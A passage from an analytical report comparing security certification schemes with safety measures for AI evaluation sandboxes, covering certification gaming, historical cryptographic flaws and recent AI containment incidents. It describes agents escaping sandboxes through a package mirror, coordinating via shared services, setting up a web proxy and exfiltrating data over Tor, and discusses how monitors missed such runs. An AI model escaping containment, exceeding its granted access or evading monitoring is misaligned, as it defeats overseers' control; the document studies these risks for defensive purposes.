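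An interim certificate lasted two years instead of five, and the vendor could extend it to five by submitting an updated report. Agencies did not have to accept interim certificates. Processing began in June 2024, and Lawlor found that the measures did not significantly shorten waiting times. This is not very surprising, since the same small staff had to process the interim requests, and vendors that wanted the full five years had to submit more paperwork.

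The next reform seems to have worked better. In October 2025 the programme told laboratories that it would review some modules more narrowly, including Level 1 software. It aimed to cut the queue to six months by the end of 2025 and eliminate it by mid-2026. The November 2026 list suggests that the programme came close to the second target, though perhaps a few months late.

The narrower reviews are probably a large part of the reason, but the lists can't prove it, because fewer submissions or more staff would have had a similar effect. The lists also can't show whether reviewers now miss more mistakes. If reviewers do, the programme has saved time by providing less assurance, and buyers can't easily tell.

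NIST is also trying to automate more of the process. Laboratories would submit their evidence in a standard machine-readable format, and software would check it against the rules and help handle reviewers' comments. This could eventually let vendors test each new version as they build it. The system was still a pilot in October 2025, so it had not yet shortened the queue. Much of a FIPS 140 review involves checking fixed requirements, which suits automation. Deciding whether an agent could find a new way out of a sandbox would be much harder to automate.

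### How often AI models and sandboxes change

In late July 2026 AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By early December it had reported on GPT-6.2 Astra and a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. Each developer had produced another model in between, so each was producing a new model about every two months.

Sandbox software changes even faster. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) covers five products for running code written by AI agents, along with the underlying software that isolates the code. Cloud Hypervisor, one of the isolation programs, had 12 releases in 464 days, about one every 39 days. The next table shows what would happen during certification if both rates continued.

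| Certificate | Time needed | New models from each developer | Cloud Hypervisor releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria EAL2, without preparation | 4–6 months | 2–3 | 3–5 |
| FIPS 140-3 Level 1, as of 2025 | About 12 months | 6 | 9 |
| Common Criteria EAL4 | 12–24 months | 6–12 | 9–19 |

A new model doesn't necessarily require a new sandbox, so an environment's certificate could remain in use for several models. But each new model may be a stronger attacker than the laboratory assumed. Zero Energy, for example, stopped GPT-5.6 Sol but neither of the Astra models that followed it. A laboratory's judgment of an environment's resistance in July could have been badly wrong by December, even if nobody had changed a setting.

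Most software releases are also less urgent than they look in the table. Cloud Hypervisor had fixes for serious published flaws on only two of its release dates, one in February 2026 and one in May. The flaw fixed in May could have let code escape from the sandbox onto the host machine. Across all five isolation programs, Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted 11 published vulnerabilities in two years and classed seven as actual or potential escapes. A certifier could probably handle urgent fixes at that rate if it had a fast procedure for them.

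The Linux kernel is a bigger problem, with about 3,500 published vulnerabilities in the same two years, or nearly five a day. Many would not help an agent escape a given sandbox, but ordinary containers, which share the host's kernel, are exposed to far more of them than virtual machines are. Someone would have to decide which fixes mattered to each certified environment.

An operator also can't safely wait for a published warning before updating. Flaws in gVisor, a sandbox developed by Google, are often fixed before they are announced. For the four most recent flaws in the study, users could install the fix between 165 and 458 days before the flaw became public. A certificate that allowed only updates labelled as security fixes would have kept those fixes out of the environment for months.

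Operators can fall behind on updates even when no certificate discourages them from updating. When Andronchik and Lokhmakov did their study in May 2026, one product, arrakis, had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for at least 471 days and lacked both serious fixes. In the edition of e2b that customers run themselves, the default version of the isolation software had not changed for 399 days. The developers of the underlying software had released fixes promptly, so the delay came from the products that used it. A certificate tied to one version would give operators another reason to delay.

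### How much of the work a second certificate can reuse

Defenders of certification reply that much of the cost is preparation, and that vendors spend less on it the second time. Corsec's *Deconstructing Common Criteria* argues that the total depends largely on how much the certificate covers, how good the vendor's documents are and whether the product's design is ready for examination. Corsec has an interest in saying this because it sells help with preparation, but GAO also found that later examinations could be faster and cheaper if vendors kept their documents up to date. Six of the seven vendors GAO visited also said that certification had improved how they developed products.

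Vendors can also reuse parts that someone else has certified. Lawlor recommends adopting a validated open-source module, such as OpenSSL's, and drawing the boundary as tightly as possible. An AI evaluator could similarly use a certified sandbox and a standard network configuration for many tests, and would then need a new examination only for the harness, services and tasks that differed. This would save less for a test like ExploitGym, which has hundreds of different tasks.

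Reuse would not make certification fast enough to repeat for every model. Even if an evaluator had all its documents ready, certification would take the four to six months that NIAP gave for EAL2, and each developer would release two or three new models in that time. Certification would therefore have to apply to an environment used for several models, with quicker checks before each test.

For a large AI developer, the time would matter more than the money. But a few hundred thousand dollars could be a serious obstacle for a nonprofit evaluator or a small company that supplies tests. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told FCW that vendors with annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million had trouble affording Common Criteria, and suggested subsidies or lower prices. AI testing also has fewer buyers to share the cost, because many evaluators build an environment for their own use. Certification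 would make more financial sense for widely shared software such as Inspect, or for a supplier like Irregular.

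## How vendors gamed certification, and how secure certified products were

Buyers who require a certificate usually accept one from an easy examination as readily as one from a hard examination, so vendors had a reason to seek easy examinations. Under Common Criteria, they could often choose which laboratory did the work, what it examined, which threats it ignored and how to describe the result, and most of this was within the rules.

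Certificates exist because buyers can't judge these products for themselves. Anderson and Fuloria point out in *Certification and Evaluation* that a certificate helps only if it costs less to certify a good product than a bad one. They cite Ben Edelman's 2006 finding that websites with the TRUSTe seal of approval were more than twice as likely to be malicious as sites picked at random. This was apparently because dishonest operators found it cheaper to buy the seal than to change their behaviour.

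### Drawing the target narrowly

Anderson and Fuloria mention a certificate for Windows NT that covered only workstations without disks. Such machines could do little more than display programs running on other machines, and few customers used Windows that way.

The IBM 4758, a card that stored banks' encryption keys, had a more serious gap in its certification. It was the first product to reach Level 4, the highest level of FIPS 140, and was protected against physical attack by layers of tamper-detecting mesh, epoxy, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors. But the certificate did not cover the Common Cryptographic Architecture, the IBM program that decided which keys could leave the card.

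*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) explains how an attacker could extract the keys without touching the hardware. The card used short 56-bit keys, which a computer could guess, and keys made of two 56-bit halves, which were too long to guess. To protect the long keys, the program released one only after encrypting it with another long key.

An attacker could request two short keys from the card and guess both, which took two days in 2001. The program did not check that the two halves of a long key belonged together, so the attacker could join the short keys to make a long key with a known value. The card would then release the bank's other keys encrypted with this long key, and the attacker could decrypt them all. According to Anderson and Fuloria, most of IBM's customers had not realised that the certificate covered only the hardware.

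A vendor can also reduce what the laboratory evaluates by assigning security functions to other products. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a study by a former evaluator at an accredited US laboratory, gives the example of a security target that leaves password checking to a company's central directory. The laboratory then assumes that password checking works and doesn't test it. Each such decision may be reasonable, but enough of them leave little to examine. Patel also describes vendors who claim so much that they can't produce the evidence, so a badly drawn boundary isn't always an attempt to game certification.

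The operator of an AI evaluation environment could certify the sandbox and leave out the package mirror or the harness. At OpenAI, such a certificate would not have covered the service that agents used to reach the internet.

### Assuming the threat away

In October 2002 Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had earned a certificate at EAL4. The laboratory had checked it against the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and covered only "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. It explicitly excluded determined attempts by hostile, well-funded attackers.

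In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, translated this into advice that customers should not connect the computer to the internet, use email on it or install software from any developer they didn't completely trust. He concluded that Microsoft had spent millions of dollars proving that Windows met an inadequate set of requirements.

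Microsoft had not written the profile to suit itself. Shapiro acknowledged that it was the most complete one available for operating systems, and that commercial versions of Unix were no better. He overstated his case when he wrote that EAL4 doesn't require anyone to examine the software. The laboratory does get access to source code at that level. *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2004), a blog post, says that people often misunderstand what a level means, and that profiles were optional and had not caught on as expected. Neither point answers Shapiro's main objection that the assumptions didn't fit the way most people used Windows.

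By its own description, the profile was also suitable for a "moderate level of risk". Shapiro (2002) called this "grade inflation" in a mailing-list post, *Windows 2000 declared secure*. He thought people in the Common Criteria community exaggerated what each level achieved because they feared assurance would otherwise look impossibly difficult.

*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes a network camera whose certification documents made an even bolder assumption, that the local network was completely safe from attackers. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the camera's network connection, where an attacker would be most likely to start.

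Someone has to check whether such assumptions hold where the product is used. Murdoch and colleagues found this idea in the Ware Report, a 1970 study for the US Department of Defense that influenced both Common Criteria and FIPS 140. It recommended certifying a computer's design, then each installation, including its communication links and the procedures of the organisation running it, and repeating the certification periodically. The two later schemes kept only the design stage.

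A security target for an evaluation environment might assume that the operator has disconnected it from the internet. Under that assumption, the environments that Irregular supplied to Anthropic could have passed certification even though their internet connection turned out to be open, because the testing laboratory would have had no duty to check it.

### Choosing a lenient laboratory

Under the Orange Book, engineers from the National Security Agency (NSA) examined products themselves. Under Common Criteria and FIPS 140, commercial laboratories examine them instead, and the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory. The vendor therefore has reason to prefer a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner.

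Shapiro told GCN in 2007 that vendors were "walking down the street to a second evaluator" when the first would not give them what they wanted. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute said some foreign laboratories were making a fortune because they were easier than American ones. *Vendor Viewpoints (from a Lab)* (2013), by a manager at the laboratory atsec, says that atsec's customers wanted quicker, cheaper evaluations and warns that lower cost meant less scrutiny and less assurance.

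Governments can also find it awkward to challenge their own laboratories. Anderson and Fuloria describe a dispute in the late 1990s over digital tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers have been at the wheel. Britain and Germany considered France's proposals insecure. The French wrote a protection profile that suited their industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government accepted the result rather than undermine confidence in a laboratory it had licensed.

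The government bodies that review laboratories' reports can also revoke their licences. But Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, and stricter laboratories had complained to them about losing business. These accounts come mostly from critics, and none measures how often vendors shopped around. Laboratories have the clearest opportunity to be lenient when they search for vulnerabilities. Patel notes that the depth of the search depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time, so a laboratory can do less without breaking a rule.

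A laboratory could make it easier for an AI environment to pass by using a weak model to attempt the escape, or by giving a strong model too small a budget. If the AI developer chose and paid the laboratory, it could favour one that did this.

### Advertising a level without its conditions

Microsoft "heavily touted" its certificate, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003). "EAL4" was easy to advertise, but it meant little without the profile. Shapiro gave the example of a customer who needs software that paints the screen black. A program that very reliably paints it red could earn EAL4 and still be useless to that customer.

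Anderson and Fuloria report that Oracle obtained Common Criteria certificates for several products and ran a campaign calling its products "unbreakable". Researchers soon found vulnerabilities in them, but senior Oracle staff still considered the campaign a great success because of its effect on sales.

Vendors benefit from a more general misunderstanding among buyers, who tend to conclude that anything certified must be secure, as Schneier on Security's *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked* (2010) observes. Patel adds that a laboratory knows which parts it tested thoroughly and which it barely tested, but the buyer sees only the word "certified". The detailed technical report stays confidential, and few buyers open the documents that are public.

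An AI developer might similarly announce that it had tested a model in a "certified environment" when the certificate covered containment but not measurement, or covered a different configuration from the one the developer used.

### The PIN entry devices

Shops use PIN entry devices to read customers' bank cards and check their PINs. In Britain's "Chip and PIN" system, the card and the device exchanged the PIN and account details unencrypted. A criminal who recorded both could make a magnetic-strip copy of the card and withdraw cash abroad. Customers' security therefore depended on stopping anyone from tapping the connection inside the device.

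In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson examined two of the most common PIN entry devices in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, bought online for less than $20 each. Both had Visa's approval, which required a device to meet one of four conditions: defeating its tamper detection would cost more than $25,000, or planting a PIN-stealing bug would cost more than $25,000, take more than ten hours or be detectable. The Ingenico device had also passed an evaluation against a Common Criteria protection profile, which required it to detect PIN taps with high probability or respond to them automatically.

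Neither device met its requirements. The Ingenico device had a switch that reacted when someone opened the case, and a sensor mesh in its circuit board to detect drilling. But the back had an unprotected compartment for optional cards. From there, the researchers could reach the payment card's data line with a bent paperclip, through a hole that left no mark on the outside. The compartment was also a convenient place to hide a recorder. On the Dione device, they drilled a 0.8 mm hole in the back and pushed in a needle.

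For the BBC programme *Newsnight*, the researchers repeated the Ingenico attack on a terminal from a London shop and obtained a journalist's card details and PIN without setting off the tamper detection. According to Murdoch and colleagues, criminals were carrying out similar attacks before the research came out.

The researchers had sent a draft of their findings to the companies and certifiers in November 2007. Visa did not acknowledge it. APACS, the British banks' trade association, replied in February 2008 that the earlier evaluations had found no specific vulnerabilities that needed further protection. It said the attack was harder than the researchers claimed and that criminals had simpler methods. It also refused to name the laboratory or release the report, citing confidentiality agreements. According to *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, by Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, APACS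 would not revoke its approval, and the devices stayed in use.

GCHQ, the intelligence agency then responsible for Common Criteria in Britain, said instead that reports on certified products had to be public, but that the Ingenico device had never been certified. A licensed laboratory had "evaluated" it for APACS, and no government certification body had checked the work. GCHQ did not object to the label "Common Criteria Evaluated", though most shopkeepers could hardly have told the difference between "evaluated" and "certified". Since nobody would name the laboratory, no authority could discipline it.

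This case is weaker evidence against full Common Criteria certification than critics sometimes suggest, because the final government review never took place. But it shows how a private body can use a respected scheme's name while leaving out the review that keeps laboratories honest. An AI developer could do the same by hiring an unnamed laboratory to apply a public standard and keeping the report secret.

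The requirement may also have been impossible to meet. Drimer and colleagues proposed, but did not build, a thin circuit that a criminal could slip into the card slot to record the same data. They doubted that any cheap, compact device could prevent this. Cards that encrypted the PIN would have helped, but the banks issued a cheaper kind, saving perhaps $1 on each of about 70 million accounts. The banks chose the cards and approved the devices, but often blamed customers for the resulting fraud.

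### ROCA

Some products had security flaws even though they had completed official certification. Infineon's security chips were used in identity cards, laptops and login devices. CRoCS, the research group that found a flaw in the chips, reports on its *ROCA* web page that the flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified under FIPS 140-2 and at Common Criteria EAL5+.

The chips generated keys for RSA, an encryption method whose security depends on keeping two large prime numbers secret. To save time, Infineon's library picked only primes of the form *p* = *kM* + (65537^*a* mod *M*), where *M* was a known product of small primes. An attacker could try possible values of *a* and, with the right one, use a known algorithm to calculate *k*. Anyone with the public key could quickly tell whether it came from the faulty library.

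Estonia had issued 750,000 vulnerable identity cards, according to Ars Technica's *Crippling crypto weakness opens millions of smartcards to cloning* (2017). Officials played down the danger to the country's electronic elections, based on an estimate that breaking one card would cost €80,000 and breaking all of them €60 billion. The cryptography blog cr.yp.to (2017) argued that the real cost was thousands of times lower.

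The same blog quotes Infineon's statement that Germany's certification body had certified its "Fast Prime" function and that nobody had discovered a mathematical weakness in the process. RSA's *ROCA BLAMING INFINEON IS THE EASY WAY OUT* (2017), a commentary from a security company, says the certifiers checked only whether the chip implemented the function securely, not whether the function itself was safe. If this is correct, buyers got weak keys even though the laboratory did its job.

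The certificates did not make the flaw easy to trace either. Janovsky and colleagues report that an Austrian organisation warned EU governments in June 2017, naming two affected products. Estonia's cards used a different certified chip with the same faulty library, and its government did not learn that they were affected until September. Certificates often refer to the certificates of components. By following these references, the researchers later connected 119 more certificates to the 16 that their software had matched directly to the flaw.

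### Encrypted USB drives

In December 2009 the German security company SySS reported that it could read the data on several encrypted USB drives "within seconds", according to IEEE Spectrum's *FIPS 140-2 Cerified Flash Drives Have Security Flaw*. The drives encrypted files with AES, which remained secure. But a program on the user's computer checked the password and, if it was correct, sent the drive a message to unlock. The unlock message was the same every time, so SySS could alter the program to send it no matter what password someone typed.

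Route Fifty's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010) identifies at least three affected models from SanDisk and Verbatim that had FIPS certificates. Reports disagree about whether Kingston's affected drives were also certified. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure* reports that Kingston recalled its drives, while SanDisk and Verbatim issued software updates.

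NIST initially thought the fault lay in the program on the computer, not in the module it had certified. That defence is weak because the drive itself accepted the same unlocking message from anyone, although FIPS Level 2 requires users to authenticate at least by role. At the time of the report, NIST had not revoked the certificates but was considering changes to the certification process. NIST's record for another Kingston drive, *Certificate #1306*, includes a warning that the validation excludes some of the software distributed with the drive. A careful buyer could find that warning, but would still have to work out whether the drive was safe without the excluded software.

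### The Dual EC random number generator

The problem with Dual EC, a method of generating random numbers, was in the standard itself. NIST approved the method in 2006, so vendors could include it in FIPS-validated modules. Encryption software makes its keys from random numbers, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys.

Dual EC used two published points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. The generator multiplied *Q* by a secret number *s* and output most of the *x*-coordinate of the resulting point, *sQ*. It then used the *x*-coordinate of *sP* as its next secret number. Whoever chose the points could have known a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person could recover *sQ* from one output by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing 16 bits, then multiply *sQ* by *d* to get *sP*. This would reveal the next secret number and every later output.

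Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out this possibility in 2007. In September 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST then advised against using Dual EC and later removed it from the standard.

FIPS testing could not have caught this weakness, because a module that implemented it correctly would give the answers the tests expected. OpenSSL's version also passed, even though a bug stopped it from working in normal use. Its developers learned of the bug only in late 2013, apparently because nobody had been using that part of the module.

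### What thousands of certificates show

These cases came to light because the products failed, so they can't show how certified products perform in general. Janovsky and colleagues tried to measure this across Common Criteria. They collected the records of 5,356 certificates, 1,631 of them active, and wrote software that extracted information from the accompanying documents and matched product names and versions to the US government's National Vulnerability Database. They checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found that 89% of the matches were correct.

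The study found at least one known vulnerability for 362 certificates, or about 7%. The real share is probably higher, because the software could match only 684 certificates to products in the database. Of those 684, 53% had a known vulnerability. That figure is probably too high for certified products as a whole, since products often enter the database because someone has found a flaw in them.

About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after certification. The other 41% were already public, but some may not have affected the certified product, because it could have included a fix that the documents don't mention. Janovsky and colleagues also ignored the boundary of the target when matching vulnerabilities to products, so they counted flaws in parts that the laboratory never examined. They defend this choice by arguing that buyers generally expect a certificate to cover the whole product.

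The researchers then tested whether products that passed more demanding examinations had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. They counted only vulnerabilities that became public while the certificate was valid. A correlation of −1 would mean that the number or severity of vulnerabilities fell consistently as the requirement rose, and 0 would mean no such relationship.

| Requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
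|---|---|---|
| Overall level (EAL) | −0.02, not significant | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Control of product versions | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Procedures for fixing flaws | 0.06 | 0.14, not significant |

Products with a higher EAL therefore tended to have less severe vulnerabilities, but not noticeably fewer. Even the relationship with severity was modest, since a correlation of −0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in rankings.

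The last row needs more discussion than it gets in the study. Janovsky and colleagues say they found no positive association, but they tested only for negative ones. For flaw-fixing procedures and the number of vulnerabilities, they report a p-value of 0.994. A test in the other direction would give about 0.006, below their threshold of 0.01. Vendors that handle reports properly may publish more of the flaws they learn about, so products with these procedures may not be less secure. But the same problem affects the whole study, because it measures the vulnerabilities that people found and disclosed.

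The study also did not compare certified products with similar uncertified ones. The most common weaknesses it found, such as memory errors and poor input checking, resembled those in open-source software. The results are compatible with certification preventing some serious flaws, but don't show that it does, because vendors of simple products may aim for higher certification levels, or careful vendors may both seek those levels and write better code.

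The researchers also read 25 updates to certificates for products with known vulnerabilities. One update came three years after certification and fixed three flaws that had been public before the certificate was issued. Another kept a vulnerable feature in the product, with instructions for users to keep it switched off. Several classed a flaw as outside the target of evaluation, with the reasoning given only in a confidential report.

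Certifiers also seem to withdraw few certificates over published flaws. The researchers found 43 certificates valid for less than a year, which suggests someone ended them early. Only two of those were for products with a known vulnerability.

### Why smart cards seem to do better

Supporters of Common Criteria usually cite smart cards. Laboratories, chip makers, card issuers and certification bodies share new attacks in a working group called JHAS and agree on how to score them. Examiners therefore start with a current list of expert attacks and depend less on one laboratory's ideas. The chip and its basic software can also stay the same for years after certification.

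Buyers also have good reasons to care about security. Banks pay for much of the fraud when criminals copy cards, and a government may have to replace a whole country's identity cards if they are insecure. These incentives seem to matter, since Drimer and colleagues found that PIN entry devices protected the banks' and merchants' secrets fairly well but their customers' details poorly.

There is some evidence that the chips are hard to attack. Janovsky and colleagues recount how researchers extracted a key from Google's Titan, a small device for secure logins. The researchers thought its protected chip was too difficult to attack directly, so they searched public certification reports for related cards that they could study more easily. Few attackers would have had the skill to take this indirect route.

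The statistics are too incomplete to confirm the cards' good reputation. Janovsky and colleagues found only two distinct vulnerabilities in certified smart cards, ROCA and the Titan flaw, which affected 23 certificates. But the industry seldom reports flaws to the public database, so the researchers left smart cards out of their correlations. Even the smart-card community missed ROCA, a mathematical weakness, for at least five years.

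AI evaluation environments currently meet few of these conditions. The models and software change too quickly, and the organisation running the test doesn't bear all the losses when containment fails.

### Flaws found before the certificate

Counting vulnerabilities in certified products misses the ones that laboratories caught before certification. Patel describes how evaluators test whether a network device refuses outdated protocols, wrong passwords, and forged or broken digital certificates. A device may support only nine of its twelve claimed encryption options, or accept a broken certificate. Patel also considers the search for published vulnerabilities a reliable way to find old flaws in third-party software, provided the vendor lists the software it used.

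But a vendor can sometimes resolve a mismatch by removing the claim from its security target and leaving the product unchanged. The certificate is then more accurate, though a customer who never reads the security target may not notice the difference. Patel's account is based partly on work at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and it includes no estimate of how often vendors fix the product or just remove the claim.

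An examination of an AI environment could produce similar benefits if the laboratory tried forbidden actions as well as confirming that ordinary tasks worked. The laboratory would also have to check why an action failed, because a failed connection is poor evidence of containment if the outside server was down.

### The US move to protection profiles

American officials responded to some of these problems by taking choices away from vendors. *Common Criteria: Embrace, Reform, Extend*, a 2011 discussion paper on Cisco's website, says that vendors had used their own security targets to set very specific limits on what a laboratory would examine. This confused customers and made other countries less willing to rely on the results. NIAP had recently begun using profiles written by technical communities, and it has since replaced assurance levels with exact conformance.

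Under exact conformance, a vendor can no longer leave out an awkward requirement or advertise a higher level than a competitor's. The profiles' published tests also give laboratories less room to be lenient, and vendors can run the same tests in advance. Not every country made the change. One of atsec's customers obtained two certificates from a single examination of its product, because one national scheme demanded exact conformance and another let the customer claim more.

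The US gave up some depth in return. Patel explains that vulnerability analysis under these profiles is mainly a search for published flaws, followed by tests that assume an attacker with only basic ability. The prescribed tests also check one requirement at a time, so they can miss a weakness that appears only when two functions interact. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, combined a shared service, a software flaw and messages from other agents.

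Exact conformance doesn't help if the profile is weak, since Windows 2000 met the profile it was tested against. Industry can also shift its pressure from individual security targets to the profile. Anderson and Fuloria give the example of American standards for high-security locks, which required them to resist picking but not "bumping", in which a burglar taps a specially cut key to open the lock. They say the vendors had in effect written the standards and tested for threats they could easily handle. AI developers would have similar influence over a profile for evaluation environments, because they know more than anyone else about how their newest models attack.

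## What governments, institutes and developers now ask of evaluation environments

Since August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and government agencies in the United States and Australia have published measures for running dangerous-capability evaluations more safely. They largely agree that evaluators should give agents little access, put more than one barrier around them, watch them as they work and be able to stop them quickly. They differ on when an agent may use the internet, and most leave the organisation running the test to check its own environment.

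### Who has to follow the new rules

None of these documents has the force of law. In the United States, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies call the technology "super intelligence" (SI), now the US government's preferred term. The practices include reporting incidents to the people affected, the government and the public.

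The agencies also define a failure, or "control incident", as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break limits set by its operator. The limits can be implicit, and the actions need not harm anyone outside the organisation. When agents got onto the internet through OpenAI's package mirror in May, that would have qualified, well before the intrusion into Hugging Face. AISI's incident would also have qualified, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid using the open internet or manipulating people.

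Australia's guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise tests of hacking ability. The guidance is advisory, so those leaders have to decide whether their own organisation meets it.

In August AISI promised to make three changes before resuming its highest-risk evaluations. Its own teams made them with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and AISI describes this as the first phase of the work. The changes apply only to AISI, which has little power over anyone else. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI can't legally compel companies even to share their models. On 22 September the prime minister committed Britain to working towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable systems, and AISI will help to write them.

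Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) probably has more force in practice. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices that it says it also follows. It has announced no penalty, but it could presumably stop supplying models to a tester that didn't comply. However, Anthropic does not describe any inspection of its partners' environments. The testers check their own, which leaves room for another misunderstanding like the one with Irregular. A supplier may also have to satisfy several developers at once, since Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes work for the world's leading AI companies.

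The plan of action in OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident covers OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and its staff and automated tools do the checking. Lu's article is a researcher's non-binding proposal for five "architectural patterns", or ways of arranging the controls in an evaluation environment.

The table compares the main measures. A dash means that a subject is not among them.

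| Subject | *Securing AI testing environments* | NIST, NSA and CISA | AISI | Anthropic | OpenAI | Lu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound access | Limited permissions | Approved list where possible; monitored gateway | Tighter limits | None by default, except to the model | Approved destinations; only a cache for high-risk work | Blocked at an outer boundary |
| Layers of isolation | Controlled environment | Single-use infrastructure; restricted contact between agents | — | Hardened sandbox | Virtual machines; two network layers | Sandbox inside a separate boundary |
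| Checks before a run | Analysis of likely misuse | Attacks on the controls before use | — | Check of settings; escape attempts by the model | Regular automated attacks | Independent check of each control |
| Task solvability | — | — | Review of test design | Confirmed for every task | — | — |
| Stated scope | Prompts not enough alone | Clear limits in the instructions | — | Limits in every prompt | — | Permissions set by evaluators |
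| Monitoring | With human oversight | With checks on the monitors | Live | Live | Reasoning, actions, networks and machines | Hidden from the agent |
| Shutdown | Tested in advance | Rapid, with automated enforcement | — | Automatic when a run leaves its scope | Pause unless staff rule out a real problem | Covers everything the agent started |
| Logs | — | Collected, kept and analysed | — | — | Shared baseline across research systems | Out of the agents' reach |
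| Outside review | — | Independent auditors | Government support | — | — | Verifier separate from the control |

### How much internet access to allow

Anthropic's rule for outside testers is that, by default, a cyber evaluation should have no internet access, and its only outside connection should be to the service that runs the model. The keys for that service should stay outside the environment.

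NIST, NSA and CISA are more permissive. They recommend a strict list of approved destinations "where possible" and a monitored gateway for any access a test needs. AISI used to allow open access by default but now says evaluators should have to justify it, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

AISI discovered its own incident because data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. An approved list limited to the sites needed for downloading tools would normally have blocked that connection. The same rule would have helped OpenAI less, because its agents escaped through a package mirror that any sensible list would have included.

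Under OpenAI's new rule, technical controls deny high-risk workloads direct internet access and "transitive" access, meaning access through another connected system. These workloads may use only a service that provides cached web content, and only when a particular task needs it. OpenAI can let other research workloads fetch live pages through the same service, case by case.

The new cache still needs careful checking, because OpenAI's earlier one let agents do more than read pages. In May, agents used it to reach Hugging Face, where one set up a small web proxy, a program that passes requests on to other sites. The new cache should prevent this if it gives high-risk agents only stored copies of pages, but an inspector would have to confirm that no agent's request can make the cache contact an outside server.

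Anthropic allows exceptions for tests that need the internet. It will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes outside its stated scope. This condition is hard to meet, because some of Anthropic's monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident when it tested them on it. The decision does at least involve a second organisation, whereas at AISI the institute that wants a realistic test also decides whether the realism justifies the risk.

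Lu suggests avoiding some of these decisions by building a simulated external system for the agent to find. Evaluators could watch what the agent does there without exposing a real company. This would suit a test of whether an agent attacks a neighbouring network, but a simulation can't reproduce everything an attacker might look up or download from the internet.

### More than one barrier

Before the incidents, Anthropic had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. When that configuration was wrong, nothing else stopped the models.

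In its new design, OpenAI assumes that an agent may take over any single workload, service or machine, including through an unknown flaw. It runs high-risk code in virtual machines and restricts network access independently at the sandbox and at the cluster of machines around it. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits, and is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can reach.

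The US agencies also tell evaluators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. They recommend single-use infrastructure and limits on how agents can communicate. OpenAI's message board depended on agents finding what earlier agents had left in a shared service, so separate, disposable services would have made it much harder to build.

Lu's version, nested containment, places the evaluation sandbox inside an outer boundary with its own controls. The monitors, the records and any simulated external system go between the sandbox and that boundary. If an agent breaks out of the sandbox, evaluators can let the run continue to see what the agent does next. They must stop the run if the agent threatens the outer boundary, if it reaches a limit they set beforehand or if they can no longer monitor it properly.

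Anthropic takes a stricter approach in its internal evaluations. Its new classifier checks for aggressive probing of the environment, escape attempts and unexpected internet access. It blocks any such action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's approach is safer for routine tests, because Lu's depends on the outer boundary holding against an agent that has just defeated the inner one. But a test of whether a model can escape would be pointless if the first attempt ended it. Evaluators also need a rule for scoring runs that a monitor ends early, since counting them all as failures could understate a model's capabilities.

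### Letting the model attack its own environment

Anthropic asks outside testers to check the environment's configuration before every evaluation. They should then have the model they are about to test look for weaknesses, first by reading the configuration and then by trying to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic also asks for close human supervision, no internet access and, ideally, a second sandbox around the whole exercise.

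This addresses the problem that attackers may become stronger after a laboratory examines and certifies an ordinary product. Here the attacker is the model to be tested. But a few failed escape attempts are weak evidence when an evaluation involves thousands of runs. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping in each run, independent of the other runs. A trial of 100 runs would have only about a 10% chance of including an escape, while an evaluation of 1,000 runs would have a 63% chance. An evaluator would need about 3,000 trial runs for a 95% chance of seeing an escape.

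Asking the model directly to escape should make each trial more revealing than an ordinary run. But the runs may not be independent. OpenAI's agents shared what they learned, so thousands of them together could find a route that none would have found in a separate trial. The method also relies on the model to try hard and report honestly.

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that both people and AI systems attack the controls before anyone relies on them. They advise using AI systems only where an action outside the agreed limits could not harm critical systems. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to test its research environments regularly, and is working towards more continuous and autonomous attacks on them.

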